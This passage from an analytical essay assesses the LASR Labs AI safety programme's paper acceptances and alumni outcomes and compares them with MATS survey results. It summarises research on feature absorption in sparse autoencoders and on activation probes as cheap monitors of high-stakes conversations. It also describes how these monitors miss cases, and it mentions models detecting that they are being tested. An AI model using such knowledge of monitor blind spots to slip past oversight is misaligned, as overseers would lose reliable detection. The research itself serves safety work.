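*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), another of the three, came from the early 2025 round. The organisers don't say which round produced the remaining paper. If it was also early 2025, and "half" refers to the main conference, that round had four papers and two got in.

The best paper award is harder to match to a paper. The high-stakes paper is a plausible winner because McKenzie gave one of the four contributed talks at an ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. But this is a guess, since ICML's schedule for the workshop lists no awards.

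| Round | Acceptances the organisers reported | Known main conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 4 of 5 teams, at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR | Specifying goals (ICLR 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | 5 of 5 papers, at NeurIPS workshops | Feature absorption (NeurIPS 2025, oral) |
| Early 2025 | Half of the papers, at NeurIPS | High-stakes interactions (NeurIPS 2025) |

The apparent fall from 100% to 50% doesn't mean the research got worse. NeurIPS's main conference rejects most submissions, so if the 50% is a main conference rate, it is probably more impressive than 100% at workshops. The absorption paper also counts twice, because Chanin and the rest of the team presented it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop before it reached the main conference.

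The sample is also small. Even if each of the five 2024 papers had only a 55% chance of getting into a workshop, all five would get in about one time in 20. Teams can revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, so the share of papers accepted somewhere tends to rise over time.

### The paper behind the oral

Chanin and colleagues found a flaw in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting language models. An SAE is a small network trained on a model's activations. It breaks each activation into a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, then rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and hope it corresponds to one concept. If a latent fired whenever a model was being deceptive, for example, they could use it as an alarm.

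The team tested whether latents are this reliable using the first letter of a word, a concept for which they always knew the right answer. They took SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and looked for the latents that best matched "starts with S", "starts with T" and so on. For comparison, they trained an ordinary probe with labels for each letter. No SAE did as well as the probes.

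For example, a latent in an early layer seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a second latent, which fired on variants of that word, fired instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much information about the letter.

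The team then checked whether the model was using that information. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction before zeroing it. The "short" latent had absorbed the letter S, and the team named the problem feature absorption.

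The team traced the cause to SAE training, which rewards using as few latents as possible. Their simplest demonstration used artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one of the rare features occur only alongside a common one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present.

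At the frequencies they chose, the common feature appears in 250 of every 1,000 inputs, and the rare one appears in 50 of those 250. Separate latents would fire 300 times. If the rare feature's latent carries both directions, the common latent doesn't need to fire on those 50 inputs, and the total falls to 250. The SAE can still rebuild every input perfectly with fewer activations, so training favours the misleading solution.

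To measure absorption in real models, the team counted words that met all of these conditions:

- The labelled probe identified the first letter correctly, but none of the main latents for that letter fired.
- Removing some other latent hurt the model's answer most, by a margin of at least 1.0 over the next latent on the team's measure of how strongly the model preferred the right letter.
- That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 to the probe's.

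The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe got right. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and rates were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Changing these settings could reduce absorption but not remove it.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent fires only weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position in the text. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. Nearly all the evidence from real models comes from one spelling task, although the team found the same effect in SAEs for two other small models. The finding still matters for safety, because a latent that appears to detect deception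 could miss an arbitrary set of deceptive cases, and checking the examples on which it fires wouldn't reveal this.

### How much of that was the programme?

The summer 2024 round ended on 20 September 2024, more than 14 months before the oral. An earlier version of the paper, by Chanin and colleagues, had five authors instead of six and addressed narrower questions about how well latents track a concept. According to a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the team had at first only hypothesised about the cause. The experiments with artificial data came later, and the final version of the paper also has a mathematical proof. So it seems the team discovered the problem during the round and did some of the work to explain it afterwards.

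This is a good result for the programme, since a project worth another year's work is better than one everyone drops in week 13. But it means that main conference papers are partly evidence of what participants did after leaving.

The team also had unusual expertise. Chanin and colleagues credit SAELens, the software they used for the artificial data, to three people, including Chanin himself and Joseph Bloom, the paper's last author and probably the team's supervisor. Chanin and William Bankes, one of the four participants behind the high-stakes paper, both gave University College London as a second affiliation. Both had probably begun academic research before they joined.

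That second paper is an example of one round's findings influencing the next. McKenzie and colleagues cited absorption among their reasons for using labelled probes instead of SAEs. They trained the probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake by the AI could cause serious harm, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, the probes ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. They performed about as well as a medium-sized language model used as the monitor, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

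The probes were much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. When they could wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, they caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. One probe flagged a harmless question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, apparently because of the word "emergency". The team therefore recommended using probes as a first filter that needs little computation, with a language model checking the uncertain cases. They also relied on GPT-4o to label the test data, though McKenzie and colleagues report that people agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6%.

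Both papers are useful, and the absorption paper would be a good result for an established research group. But they are the best of roughly a dozen or more, so they are better evidence of what a team can achieve than of what a typical team achieves. Reviewers also don't judge whether a paper makes an AI disaster less likely, which is now the programme's stated aim. One reason to count papers anyway is that peer review is the only quality check in this record that the organisers and participants didn't carry out themselves.

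### What happened to the alumni

In April 2024, little more than half a year after the round, LASR Labs said that three people from the previous cohort were working at the UK AI Safety Institute and one was on the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Those four were 18% of the 22 participants. It also said that "several others" were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in their PhD programmes. If "several" meant five, the total would be nine, or 41%.

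By March 2026, LASR Labs was reporting that 90% of alumni had "gone on to work in AI safety/security". The two figures could both be right, since alumni had had more time to find jobs and later cohorts started with more experience. But the organisers didn't say how many alumni the 90% covered, how they found out what people were doing, or what counted as work in the field.

Each of these could change the figure a lot. Suppose the programme had 100 alumni, 60 answered a survey and 54 of those worked in AI safety. The organisers could truthfully report that 90% of respondents worked in the field, but the rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, and people who have left the field have less reason to reply. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who took a six-month contract and then left. The employers on the organisers' list include Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and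 the EU's AI Act office. Jobs there may be just as valuable, but they aren't the technical research jobs that the programme mainly prepares people for.

The call for winter 2027, which closed in September 2026, gave the same 90%. The winter 2026 cohort had finished by then, so either its members did about as well as earlier ones or the organisers hadn't updated the number.

### What would they have done otherwise?

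Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much the programme helped, because the organisers choose people who are already likely to enter the field. They seek applicants who want to join technical AI safety teams within a year, and reject most of them.

Consider two invented programmes with 20 participants each.

| | Selective programme | Beginners' programme |
|---|---|---|
| Would have entered AI safety anyway | 17 | 4 |
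| Entered AI safety after taking part | 18 | 12 |
| Rate the programme can report | 90% | 60% |
| Extra people in the field | 1 | 8 |

The selective programme has the better rate, but the beginners' programme brings in eight times as many extra people. LASR Labs probably admits people more like those in the selective programme, but there is no public data on how many of its participants would have entered the field anyway.

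Counting extra people also leaves out some benefits. The programme might help someone get a job in six months instead of two years, or make them a better researcher. But if an alumnus takes a job that another good candidate would have filled, the field gains only the difference between their contributions.

Felix Hofstätter's career illustrates the difficulty. He went from the 2023 deception team to Apollo Research and a supervising role at LASR Labs. According to ICML, he was the last of four authors on a 2025 poster about whether language models can detect when they are being tested.

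His team is apparently the one failure in the 2023 publication figures, though he presumably appears as a success in the career figures. The career figures are more accurate in his case, since he stayed in the field and came back to guide newer researchers. But he already had a grant for AI safety research before the 2023 round, so he might well have stayed without the programme. It may have given him collaborators and experience of leading a paper, but it's impossible to tell from his CV how much difference that made.

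### How MATS assessed its own summer

MATS, formerly SERI MATS, published much more about its summer 2023 round, in which 15 mentors supervised 60 scholars. It asked scholars about their skills and career obstacles, and asked mentors what they thought of the scholars. On average, scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme 8.9 out of 10 and their mentors 8.0. These scores may be inflated because the scholars had just spent a summer with their mentors and a group of friends. The 9.25 that LASR Labs later reported from its own participants may be inflated for the same reason.

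The mentors' opinions are more informative. When asked how strongly they supported each scholar continuing their research, mentors answered at least 7 out of 10 for 94% of the scholars. They rated scholars' research taste 7.1 on average, on a scale where 7 meant a scholar could usually find and pursue promising directions independently. But mentors had generally chosen these scholars themselves, applied different standards and didn't all reply.

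MATS also asked scholars what they would have done without it. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% that they might have studied independently and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company (they could give more than one answer). Many were therefore already heading towards research, which is the selection problem again. When MATS asked scholars to compare their summer there with the alternative, all 17 who replied said the alternative would have been less useful, and eight of them said much less. This is weak evidence, because 43 scholars didn't answer and there was no comparison group, but it does address what difference MATS made.

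One finding supports LASR Labs' focus on papers. At the end of the MATS summer, 75% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, a higher share than at the start. A programme that leaves each participant with a paper addresses this obstacle. LASR Labs argues similarly, promising "a published result and evidence that you can do research". But the MATS figure measures only what newcomers believed they lacked, and employers may put less weight on papers than newcomers expect.

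MATS was also more open about what had gone badly. It concluded that it had admitted some scholars whose likely impact didn't justify mentoring them, and that it could have identified them with better applications. It thought 23 seminars were too many, and scholars gave its introductory course mixed reviews. It said it was too early to judge the effect on careers and planned to follow up with scholars six to 12 months after the programme.
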